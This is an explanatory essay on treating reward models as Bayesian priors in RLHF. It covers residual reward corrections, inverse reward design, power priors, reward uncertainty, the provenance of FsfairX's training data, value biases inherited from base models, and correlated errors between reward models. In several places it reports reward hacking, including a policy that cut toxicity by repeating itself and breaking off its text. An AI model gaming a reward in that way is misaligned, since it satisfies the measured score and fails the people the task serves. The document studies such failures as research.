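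In the robot tasks, the bound on the correction is loose. It applies to each step, so the corrections can change the reward gap between two 50-step segments by up to 100. The loss also doesn't pull the correction towards zero, so $r^0$ serves mostly as a starting point.

Because the correction is bounded, the scale of $r^0$ matters. Multiplying $r^0$ by ten would make the correction a tenth as strong relative to it. Cao and colleagues guard against this by dividing $r^0$ by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. The prior therefore does have a width, set by the ratio between the bound on the correction and the scale of $r^0$.

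### How the robots did

The starting rewards came from three sources. Some were hand-written rules, such as a penalty for the distance from the robot's hand to an object and from the object to its goal. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote others from a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and Cao and colleagues kept whichever of five attempts ran best. The rest came from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. Only this last kind is a trained network, and none of the three was learned from preference pairs, so the experiments do not directly test an RLHF reward model as a starting point.

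On eight simulated tasks, the method generally learned faster than PEBBLE, an established method that learns its reward from comparisons alone. The advantage was largest when the comparisons were unreliable. On a button-pressing task with 10% of the labels flipped, a comparison-only method succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a hand-written starting reward raised this to 99%, the GPT-5 reward to 91%, and the reward from demonstrations to 47%. With 15% of the labels flipped, the success rates were 2%, 46%, 49% and 29%, in the same order.

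Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, the policy trained with a hand-written starting reward picked up a cube and carried it to a goal 95% of the time, while PEBBLE's never did. The gap was smaller for pushing the cube, where the success rates were 95% and 90%.

Cao and colleagues tried two ways of reusing a reward network trained on demonstrations. When they continued training it on new comparisons, success at button-pressing stalled at 20%, because the network almost stopped changing once the type of loss switched. Freezing the same network and learning a correction brought success to 100%.

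### When the starting reward was poor

The correction made up for incomplete starting rewards in the two tasks tested. Policies trained on the starting rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, but those trained with the correction reached 100%.

GPT-5's reward for a walking robot added up points for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still at the right height already earned half the maximum. The benchmark's own reward instead multiplies posture by speed. The correction network had to cancel the reward for standing still before it could add anything useful, and learning was slower than with a hand-written rule that covered only staying upright.

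Cao and colleagues then reversed the sign of a hand-written reward, so it rewarded the opposite of what they wanted. The button-pressing robot still reached 100%. Within 50,000 steps, or about 500 comparisons, the combined reward agreed with nearly all the true preferences. On a door-unlocking task the robot also recovered but learned more slowly than PEBBLE, so starting from a misleading reward can be worse than starting without one.

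A narrow Gaussian prior centred on the reversed reward would have delayed this recovery for much longer. The robot recovered partly because the correction network also receives the value of $r^0$ as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred movements and correct for the reversal. For example, where the reversed reward is 0.3, a correction of −0.6 is within the bound and restores the original −0.3. Here $r^0$ serves more as evidence that the network learns to interpret from the labels than as a belief.

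### Reward scores as testimony

Statisticians have well-developed methods for using another person's opinion as evidence. Peter Morris proposed in 1974 that a decision maker should treat an expert's stated probabilities as data, and ask how likely the expert would be to state them under each possible truth. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this the supra-Bayesian procedure and contrasts it with the linear opinion pool, which takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys many such methods, both for groups that want a consensus and for individuals who consult experts.

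Suppose a reward model scores one response 2 points higher than another. Before seeing the scores, the developer thinks that true gaps vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model's estimates scatter around the true gap with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the true gap centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and this becomes the prior for any new labels. If the developer knew that the reward model had its sign reversed, the same scores would put the centre at −1.

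A developer with no opinion of their own would end up with a Gaussian centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 1, which is the prior in Cao and colleagues' derivation. Centring a prior on a reward model thus amounts to treating its score as an estimate known to be unbiased, when one has no other information. The width $s$ is then the typical size of the reward model's errors, which a developer can at least try to measure.

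Suppose a second reward model also gives a gap of 2. If its errors are independent of the first model's, the belief moves to 1.33 and narrows to 0.58. If it is a copy of the first, the belief should stay where it was. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a way to combine experts, models or other sources that allows for such dependence. This matters for reward models because many share a base model or training data.

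To use testimony, the developer therefore needs, in addition to a score, an initial belief, a model of how reports relate to the truth, and some idea of what the sources have in common.

### A written reward as an observation

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to reward functions that engineers write by hand. In its example, Alice builds a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on terrain that has only dirt and grass. Later Rob encounters lava. Her reward function gives no sensible value for lava, so a robot that took the function literally might drive straight in.

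They propose that Rob should regard the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants. The likelihood assumes that she tends to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \;\propto\; \exp(k\,V)$$

Here $V$ is the average true reward Rob would earn in the training environment by following the written reward, and $k$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

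Suppose two candidates for the true reward agree about dirt and grass, but in one lava is harmless and in the other crossing it loses 10 points. Because the training environment has no lava, Alice would have been equally likely to write the same function in either case, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two candidates unchanged. A Gaussian prior with the same width everywhere would instead centre the reward for lava on whatever Alice's function happened to imply, with the same uncertainty as the rewards for dirt and grass.

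But uncertainty alone doesn't keep Rob out of the lava. Suppose Rob assigns a probability of 0.9 to the lava being harmless. The direct route earns 8 points if it is harmless and −2 if it isn't, while a detour earns 6. The direct route's expected reward is 7, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a separate preference for avoiding risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, including choosing the plan with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

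For a reward model, the nearest thing to Alice's training environment is the set of preference pairs it learned from. Its scores deserve little trust on kinds of responses missing from those pairs, and someone who has only the scores can't tell which kinds those are. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states that the inference also assumes we know how the agent will act on a reward and what options the designer chose from. It would be hard to list all the reward models that a company might have released instead of the one it did.

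The exact calculation is usually infeasible, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one of them, Rob works out how the written reward would make a robot behave in the training environment, then reasons as if he had watched Alice demonstrate that behaviour $k$ times. The more he trusts her as a designer, the larger $k$ is, and these imaginary demonstrations act much like the imaginary coin tosses in a beta prior.

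### Discounting old judgements

If the old preference labels themselves are available, a developer can discount them directly. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior in 2000 for using data from earlier studies:

$$p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, a) \;\propto\; p(D_{\text{old}} \mid \theta)^{a}\; p(\theta), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

The old data count in full when $a = 1$, as in ordinary sequential updating, and are ignored when $a = 0$. For the coin with 300 heads and 100 tails, ten tails in a row lowered the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.73. If $a$ is 0.1, the old tosses count as 30 heads and 10 tails, and the same ten tails lower the estimate to 0.60. If $a$ is 0.01, the old tosses count as 3 heads and 1 tail, and the estimate falls to 0.21.

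For preference pairs, this means giving every old pair $a$ times the weight of a new one in the loss. The algebra is the same as in the earlier case where a small $\beta$ multiplied the weight of a reward model's evidence by ten, except that the exponent now reduces that weight. The exponent also relates the two widths in the vote example. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power $a$ divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{a}$, so if the starting prior is flat, $s = 0.1$ becomes $s = 1$ when $a$ is 0.01. A developer who prefers the wide prior is in effect discounting the narrow one's evidence by 99%.

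Stating the choice this way at least makes it easier to argue about. One can ask whether last year's labelers, working from last year's instructions, should count for a tenth as much as this year's. But using the formula requires the full old likelihood, which a published reward model doesn't include, and the formula doesn't determine $a$.

### Reward models that carry a posterior

The remaining option is to build reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) usefully separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from people disagreeing about which of two responses is better, and more labels won't change that. The other arises when there is too little data to determine the model's weights, which more labels would fix. The width of a prior on rewards should reflect only the second kind.

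*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such models, explains one of the simplest designs. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights start with a Gaussian prior centred at zero. After training, a second Gaussian approximates the posterior, centred on the MAP weights. With a single feature, its standard deviation is

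$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum p(1-p)\,d^2}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the prior's precision (one over its variance), and each preference pair contributes according to $d$, the difference between its two responses on that feature, and $p$, the predicted preference probability. If $\lambda$ and every $d$ are 1 and the pairs are close calls, each label adds about 0.25. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 after 12 labels and to 0.1 after 396. So somebody who puts a width of 0.1 on a reward gap claims to know as much as if about 400 people had voted on that very comparison.

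This prior is written down explicitly, unlike the implicit regularisation that Chaudhari and colleagues count as a prior. But it covers only the final layer and takes the features as given. To save computation, *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, as earlier work does. Because that factor is never more than 0.25, omitting it makes each label count at least four times as much as it should. This makes the intervals too narrow, though a separate scaling factor can widen them again.

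*RewardUQ* tested this design against several kinds of ensemble, which measure uncertainty by the spread among many reward estimates. The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings but fell behind one of the ensembles after training on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting network made more difference than the method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general-purpose model. An old reward model's features can evidently be useful even if nobody treats its scores as a prior. *RewardUQ* leaves open whether the uncertainty estimates help in training a policy.

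### Uncertainty does not imply caution

The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes a posterior over a reward model's weights as the source of a theoretically grounded penalty, to be subtracted from uncertain rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Bayes' rule by itself does the reverse. If the reward of a response is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, averaging the likelihood $\exp(r/\beta)$ over it has the same effect as a known reward of

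$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 is treated as scoring 2, so it ranks above one that is certain to score 1.5. The same averaging led K-learning to favour uncertain actions. To make uncertainty lower the score instead, Hahami and colleagues imagine an opponent who may replace the believed distribution with a worse one but incurs a penalty for moving away from it. The plus sign then becomes a minus, and the uncertain response scores 0. The caution comes from the imagined opponent, much as Rob's came from a separate rule about risk.

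They add that the penalty is only as good as the standard deviation it uses, and that ordinary labels make the standard deviation harder to estimate well, because a labeler who is 51% sure gives the same label as one who is 99% sure.

### Choosing what to ask

The most striking gains so far come from using uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label, as APReL does for robots. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this with a nine-billion-parameter language model. Their reward model has 100 extra parts, each of which adds the output of a small trained network to that of a small network with fixed random weights, which they call a prior network. A residual reward model has the same structure, but Cao and colleagues use an informed guess in place of the random function. After training, the 100 parts tend to agree on comparisons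 that the labels have settled and to disagree on others. For every prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the parts disagree most.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating both models continually as labels arrived, which helped even without the uncertainty estimates. The labels also came from a larger reward model instead of people. That model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and human choices may not fit it as well. The random prior networks contain no knowledge of anyone's preferences. They are useful only because their outputs differ from one another, and a single score provides no such differences.

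### A posterior passed from round to round

Other recent methods use distributions differently. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for the reward after each token, and reports better reward models and policies than with Bradley–Terry training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is in use. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) deals with models that score the steps of a solution. The unknown is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from a given step, so developers can check a score by having the policy finish the solution from that step many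 times and counting the correct answers.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, come closest to using an earlier posterior as a new prior in the way the mathematics requires. They try to recover the reward function behind a language model that reinforcement learning has made less toxic. Each preference pair contains a text from this model, treated as preferred, and one from the original model. They divide the pairs into five separate rounds and pass the whole approximate posterior, including its spread, from one round to the next.

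The posterior narrowed in every round, and accuracy and calibration improved. The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because every pair adds to the precision in the formula for the Bayesian final layer, including duplicates and mislabelled pairs. Bou and colleagues also find that uncertainty increases with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. The increase also follows largely from the model's form, since their reward is linear in the features, but it is still a useful warning sign.

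Their last test is more informative because it used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the mean of the first round's posterior, the policy learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. With the means from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. A developer could have taken the wide posterior after the first round as a reason to gather more comparisons before training. But that uncertainty could not protect the policy during training, which used only the mean.

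## Whose judgement a learned prior carries

MaPPO's labels and its supposed prior both come from a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The model is free to download from Hugging Face, where its model card, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, at one point showed about 12,000 downloads in a month. Lan and colleagues treat its scores as prior knowledge, so they rely on many decisions that other people made. Meta chose the text for the underlying language model, several projects chose who would compare responses and under what instructions, and the training method merged conflicting answers.

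### Where the scores came from

The model card names the base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the training script, but it lists no training data. The licence derives from a preference dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which is one hint. In *Training details*, a thread on the model's discussion page, MicPie asked whether the developers had used their published recipe for earlier models, and learned only that it was similar.

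Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide a better record in *RLHF Workflow*. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model from the same base model on mix2, a mixture of ten public datasets. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, it scored 99.4 for chat, 65.1 for harder chat, 87.8 for safety and 86.4 for reasoning. A copy of the developers' documentation, ecosyste.ms' *rlhf-reward-modeling-quickstart*, gives the same four scores for FsfairX. FsfairX is therefore almost certainly the model described in the paper, although neither the card nor the documentation says so outright, and the card's figures for safety and reasoning are one or two points higher.

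| Dataset in mix2 | Who compared the responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 115,396 |
| SHP | Reddit users, by voting | 93,301 |
| HelpSteer | People | 37,131 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | People | 26,874 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 |
| Capybara, OpenOrca and Argilla-Math | GPT-4 | 24,155 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 |

GPT-4 supplied 62% of these 849,000 comparisons, people 32% and GPT-3.5 the remaining 6%. (In UltraInteract the pairs contrast correct and incorrect solutions, so GPT-4's taste probably matters less there.)

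Every pair has the same weight in the loss, so a dataset's influence depends on how many pairs it has. UltraFeedback accounts for 19% of the prompts but 40% of the pairs, because it has four responses to every prompt and Dong and colleagues used all the comparisons among them except ties. HH-RLHF, which has one pair for nearly every prompt, accounts for 34% of the prompts and 14% of the pairs.

"Preferred" also means something different from one dataset to the next, but the reward model has to express all of these meanings as a single number. SHP takes its pairs from 18 Reddit forums, including ones for baking questions and for debate, and the preferred comment is the one that more users liked. Dong and colleagues kept a pair only if one comment's score was more than twice the other's. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including verbosity. PKU-SafeRLHF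 has separate judgements of helpfulness and safety.

Where datasets had numerical ratings, Dong and colleagues also removed pairs whose ratings differed only slightly, because such labels tend to be noisy. This filter makes sense for a model meant to pick the better response, but MaPPO uses the model's scores to recognise near-ties, the kind of pair the filter removed.

### The same prompts and the same judge

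Lan and colleagues train their policies on UltraFeedback's prompts, so FsfairX had very likely already learned from GPT-4's comparisons of other language models' responses to the same prompts. This overlap probably makes FsfairX's scores more accurate than they would be on prompts it had not seen, so MaPPO's results may not fully carry over to such prompts.

GPT-4 also scores the finished policies on MT-Bench, and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, judges them on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. A policy that had learned GPT-4's preferences through the reward model would do well on these benchmarks whether or not people shared those preferences. This doesn't obviously favour MaPPO over DPO, since both learn from the same reward model, but MaPPO takes more information from it.

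Human raters preferred MaPPO's answers on 59% of prompts, which is the best evidence that the improvement is more than a closer match to GPT-4's taste. Those prompts came from "the prompt set", apparently UltraFeedback again. Benchmarks with checkable answers are further evidence. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the Llama 3 policy scored 77.0 with DPO and 82.0 with MaPPO, though the 7B Qwen policy gained only 0.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Llama 3 policy rose from 51.5 to 58.2, but UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, so that test isn't fully separate from the training data.

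The four reward models that Lan and colleagues compared also have a lot in common. Three of them are based on Llama 3 or 3.1, and two of those come from the same developers. In the experiments with Llama 3, the policy and FsfairX both start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

AI labels are now an ordinary part of reward modelling, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists them alongside human ones. But an AI judge still needs guidelines. UltraFeedback's makers told GPT-4 to judge instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A label therefore reflects the criteria they chose and how GPT-4 applies them, which depends on OpenAI's training data and labellers. The labels still carry people's judgements indirectly, but outsiders can't tell whose they are.

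### When labelers disagree

Human labels have a similar problem on a smaller scale. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly by how well their rankings matched its researchers' own. The contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time, but people who weren't selected this way might agree less. If all pairs were equally difficult and labelers chose independently, 72% agreement would mean that about 83% of labelers shared the majority view on each pair, so a single label would record the minority view about one time in six. At the 68% agreement reported for early work on summarisation, it would do so one time in five.

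*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* lists incorrect and ambiguous preference pairs among the main obstacles to accurate reward models. Some minority labels are mistakes, such as when a labeler misreads a response, but others may come from labelers who understood both responses and wanted something different from the majority. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training treats both kinds of label the same way, and either kind makes the fitted reward gap smaller.

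*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that fitting one reward function to people with different preferences can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

Suppose a prompt asks for an opinion on a poem, and there are three possible responses: a blunt one, a gentle one and a vague one. Sixty percent of the labelers like the blunt response best, then the gentle one, then the vague one. The other 40% like the gentle one best, then the vague one, and can't stand the blunt one. The labelers compare every pair equally often, and each always picks the response they rank higher.

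| Response | Rank for 60% | Rank for 40% | Average Borda points | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Gentle | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| Vague | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.24 |

Most labelers prefer the blunt response to the gentle one, but the fitted model gives the gentle response a higher reward and predicts that 58% of labelers would choose it.

This happens because a maximum likelihood fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The blunt response wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. The gentle response wins 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the vague one, for an average of 70%, and so needs a higher reward. Without the vague response, the blunt one would come out ahead by 0.41. The winner therefore depends on a response that nobody ranks first. (The match with Borda points is exact only if every response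 has a score of its own and all pairs are equally common. In a real reward model, where one network scores everything and some comparisons are much more common than others, it is approximate.)

The Borda count isn't a bad rule, and many people would consider the gentle response a sensible compromise. Others would follow the majority, or try hardest to avoid a response that 40% of people can't stand. A developer who minimises the usual loss adopts one of these views about how to treat disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

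The fitted gap also hides the disagreement. A gap of 0.31 looks like a near-tie, although nobody in the example is indifferent. MaPPO would push the losing response down less here, just as it does for the second of two good algebra solutions. A small gap can mean that people find two responses about equally good or that they firmly disagree, and the method treats both cases the same way.

Lambert explains that developers collect preferences because directly capturing complex human values in one reward function is "effectively impossible". Yet a standard reward model is still one function, and the loss merges people's preferences into it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) presents ArmoRM, one of the alternatives that Lan and colleagues tried. ArmoRM scores a response on several separate objectives, then combines the scores with weights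 from another part of the network. Anyone can read those weights, so part of the merging is visible, but disagreement between people about a single objective stays hidden.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model's training starts from the weights of a language model, so its preferences come from that model as well as from the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with half asking about the worst thing. For each prompt they computed the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, rather than for a sample of answers. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest,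 while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a list of 263 words that psychologists have sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Among answers to the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if it reflects values. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

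These differences are relative, because both groups of models had more communion (relationship) words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

A second list, of 2,040 words about moral concerns, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But on questions about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. A model that ranks loyalty words highly on both kinds of question may just give those words high scores whatever the question.

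Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction training. They also used DPO's implicit reward formula to work out which reward function would turn Gemma, as the reference model, into Llama, as the policy. They weighted the result so that tokens neither model would ever produce didn't dominate. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward and "Love" the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and the difference generally grew with model size.

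Developers may still have happened to use different preference data with Llama than with Gemma. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through the two passes over the data. It then levelled off and never closed.

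In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, while the source of the pairs made little difference. Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the bias takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

More training data doesn't always remove the differences that reward models inherit from their base models. Reward models trained from Qwen, a Chinese model family with an even stronger leaning towards communion, still differed from those trained from Llama and Gemma after 100,000 preference pairs. In another group's reward models, a striking gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs. That group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

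In Bayesian terms, the base model acts as an implicit prior on the reward function, and the preference data partly override it. We know how many coin tosses a beta prior is worth, but we have only a rough estimate of how much data this prior is worth, based on two small models and one pair of values. Christian and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation, which may leave more of the base model intact than full training would. FsfairX was trained on several times more pairs than their threshold, but it is larger than the models they trained, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it favours agency.

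### Reward models and survey respondents

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined more directly whose opinions reward models reflect, by comparing seven open reward models with people's survey answers. One source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Another was PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds gave feedback to language models.

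Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle turned these scores into percentages by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, then measured how closely they matched the percentages of a group of people who chose each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all PRISM respondents together, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. The match depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of group.

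However, the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean that all seven put the groups in the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less closely.

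The reward models could rank the groups similarly without favouring the same answers. Suppose a reward model scores two answers almost equally, which gives 50% for each. A group that splits evenly on the question then matches it perfectly, while a group that splits 90 to 10 gets a match of only 0.6. If several reward models score answers to political questions this way, groups with more internal disagreement will rank higher with all of them. People at each political extreme probably agree with one another more than members of most groups do, which would help explain their low rank.

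Elle also used two datasets of stereotypes, on which the models differed much more. UltraRM, which comes from the makers of UltraFeedback, consistently scored stereotyped sentences higher than ones that contradicted the stereotype, while most of the others showed little preference. On questions where the right answer was sometimes that nobody could know, one model never chose that answer and another strongly favoured it.

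If a single reward model could represent different groups on request, its default opinions would matter less. Elle tested three additions to the prompt across 180 groups: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question whose answer identified the group. Most models matched the target group better without these additions, and the effects were small. On one of the stereotype tests, the additions made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

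This is perhaps unsurprising, because reward models are trained to score responses, with little training in adopting a point of view. Methods that infer a person's rewards from a few examples may work better. Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models could behave differently.

### A prior that nobody holds

Lan and colleagues write that experts with domain knowledge usually construct priors, but they took the numbers in their own prior from FsfairX, a model they downloaded. If asked why the gap between two particular responses should be 0.03, they could only report that FsfairX gave those scores. A subjective Bayesian could defend such a number as their own opinion, one they would bet on, and Jaynes's engineer could point to calculations of stress and wear.

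It is hard to find anyone else whose judgement the prior carries. Meta didn't choose its pretraining text to express a view about algebra solutions. The Reddit users voted on comments about baking, and the annotators judged particular pairs under somebody else's instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-4, but UltraFeedback's makers decided what to ask it. Dong and colleagues chose the mixture and judge it mainly by accuracy on RewardBench. All of them influenced the scores, but none of them holds the resulting set of opinions or has agreed to defend it, so on this argument the prior belongs to nobody.

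A statistician might reply that the same is true of many ordinary priors. People often use a uniform or Gaussian prior because it is conventional and makes the algebra easy, and few of them would say it describes their own beliefs. Others combine several experts' opinions, as in the methods that Genest and Zidek survey, and the result may match no single expert's view. Robbins estimated his priors from data, and in Gelman and Shalizi's view a prior doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs.

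This is a good answer to the demand for an owner, but it doesn't make a reward model much like a conventional prior. Even if nobody needs to believe a prior, somebody should be able to state what went into it. A conventional prior fits on one line, so a critic can see what it assumes, replace it and find out how much the answer changes. FsfairX has about eight billion parameters. An analyst who pools experts normally knows who they are and decides how much each one counts. In mix2, how much each dataset counted depended on how many pairs it happened to contain, and outsiders have to match benchmark scores just to work out which datasets FsfairX learned from.

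We can examine a reward model far more thoroughly than a person. For one test, Christian and colleagues used 2,040 words and 54 prompts to get about 110,000 scores from each model, far more than any expert would give. Fatigue or a wish to impress an interviewer can distort an expert's answers, but not a reward model's scores. Researchers can also retrain a reward model from a different base model to find out where a preference came from, a test they can't run on an expert. Dong and colleagues checked whether their reward model favours long responses and found an average correlation between length and reward of 0.06, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM.

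But a complete search is possible only for very short answers. The earlier work on "Love" and "Freedom" found similar patterns in longer ones, though it could only search for high-scoring examples, not check every possible answer. An audit also finds only the kinds of preference that somebody thought to look for, and it describes those preferences without giving reasons for them. A person who puts freedom above love can explain why, listen to objections and perhaps change their mind.

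Developers can at least collect reasons along with the labels. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators wrote a justification for each preference, and a reward model trained on the data ranked first of more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. Critics can use these justifications to dispute individual labels, but the justifications don't explain the score the network gives a new response.

That leaves the developers who use a reward model. They can't vouch for every judgement behind it, but they can adopt its scores as their own assumption and take responsibility for how well it works on their prompts and for their users. Lan and colleagues partly do this when they warn that reward models may misrepresent human values and call for auditing and transparency. For FsfairX, listing the training datasets on the model card would be a first step.

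## How errors in a learned prior carry through

A list of a reward model's training datasets would also help developers avoid counting the same preference labels twice, which happens when they use the model as a prior and then update on labels it has already learned from.

### Counting labels twice

Suppose a set of labels moves someone from even odds to a 73% probability that response A is better than response B. The odds are then about 2.7 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 1. Independent evidence adds on this scale, so a second, independent set of equal strength would raise the log-odds to 2 and the probability to 88%. But if the second set only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 73%. If half of its evidence is new, the log-odds should be 1.5 and the probability 82%.

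This can't be detected from Bayes' rule alone, because the multiplication looks the same in all three cases. Detecting it requires knowing which labels each component learned from. These are easy to identify for MaPPO, where one reward model supplies both the labels and the supposed prior, but hard for a downloaded reward model with no list of training datasets.

### Reward models that share their errors

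Double counting is harder to notice when the evidence comes through several reward models. Suppose a developer averages the scores of $n$ models whose errors are equally large, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The average is then only as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models.

| Models averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
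| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models, and adding more models can't raise that figure above 1.25. If the errors are normally distributed and each of the five models on its own justifies log-odds of 1 in favour of response A, together they justify a probability of 77%. Treating the models as independent would give 99%.

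The 0.8 is only an illustration, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found one source of such correlations. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each for every task, again with different seeds, giving 25 per size and task. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs similar to their training data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

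The differences appeared when a reward model chose the best of several responses. Other reward models gave the chosen response a lower score, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it much lower than models with the same seed did. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models that share pretraining therefore tend to overrate the same responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a response is good than it appears to be.

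Averaging reward models helped more when they differed in pretraining. For summaries, the output chosen by a five-model average beat an ordinary output of the same policy 90% of the time if the five had different pretraining seeds and 87.3% if they shared one. Outputs chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a language model that was not trained on those data as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse.

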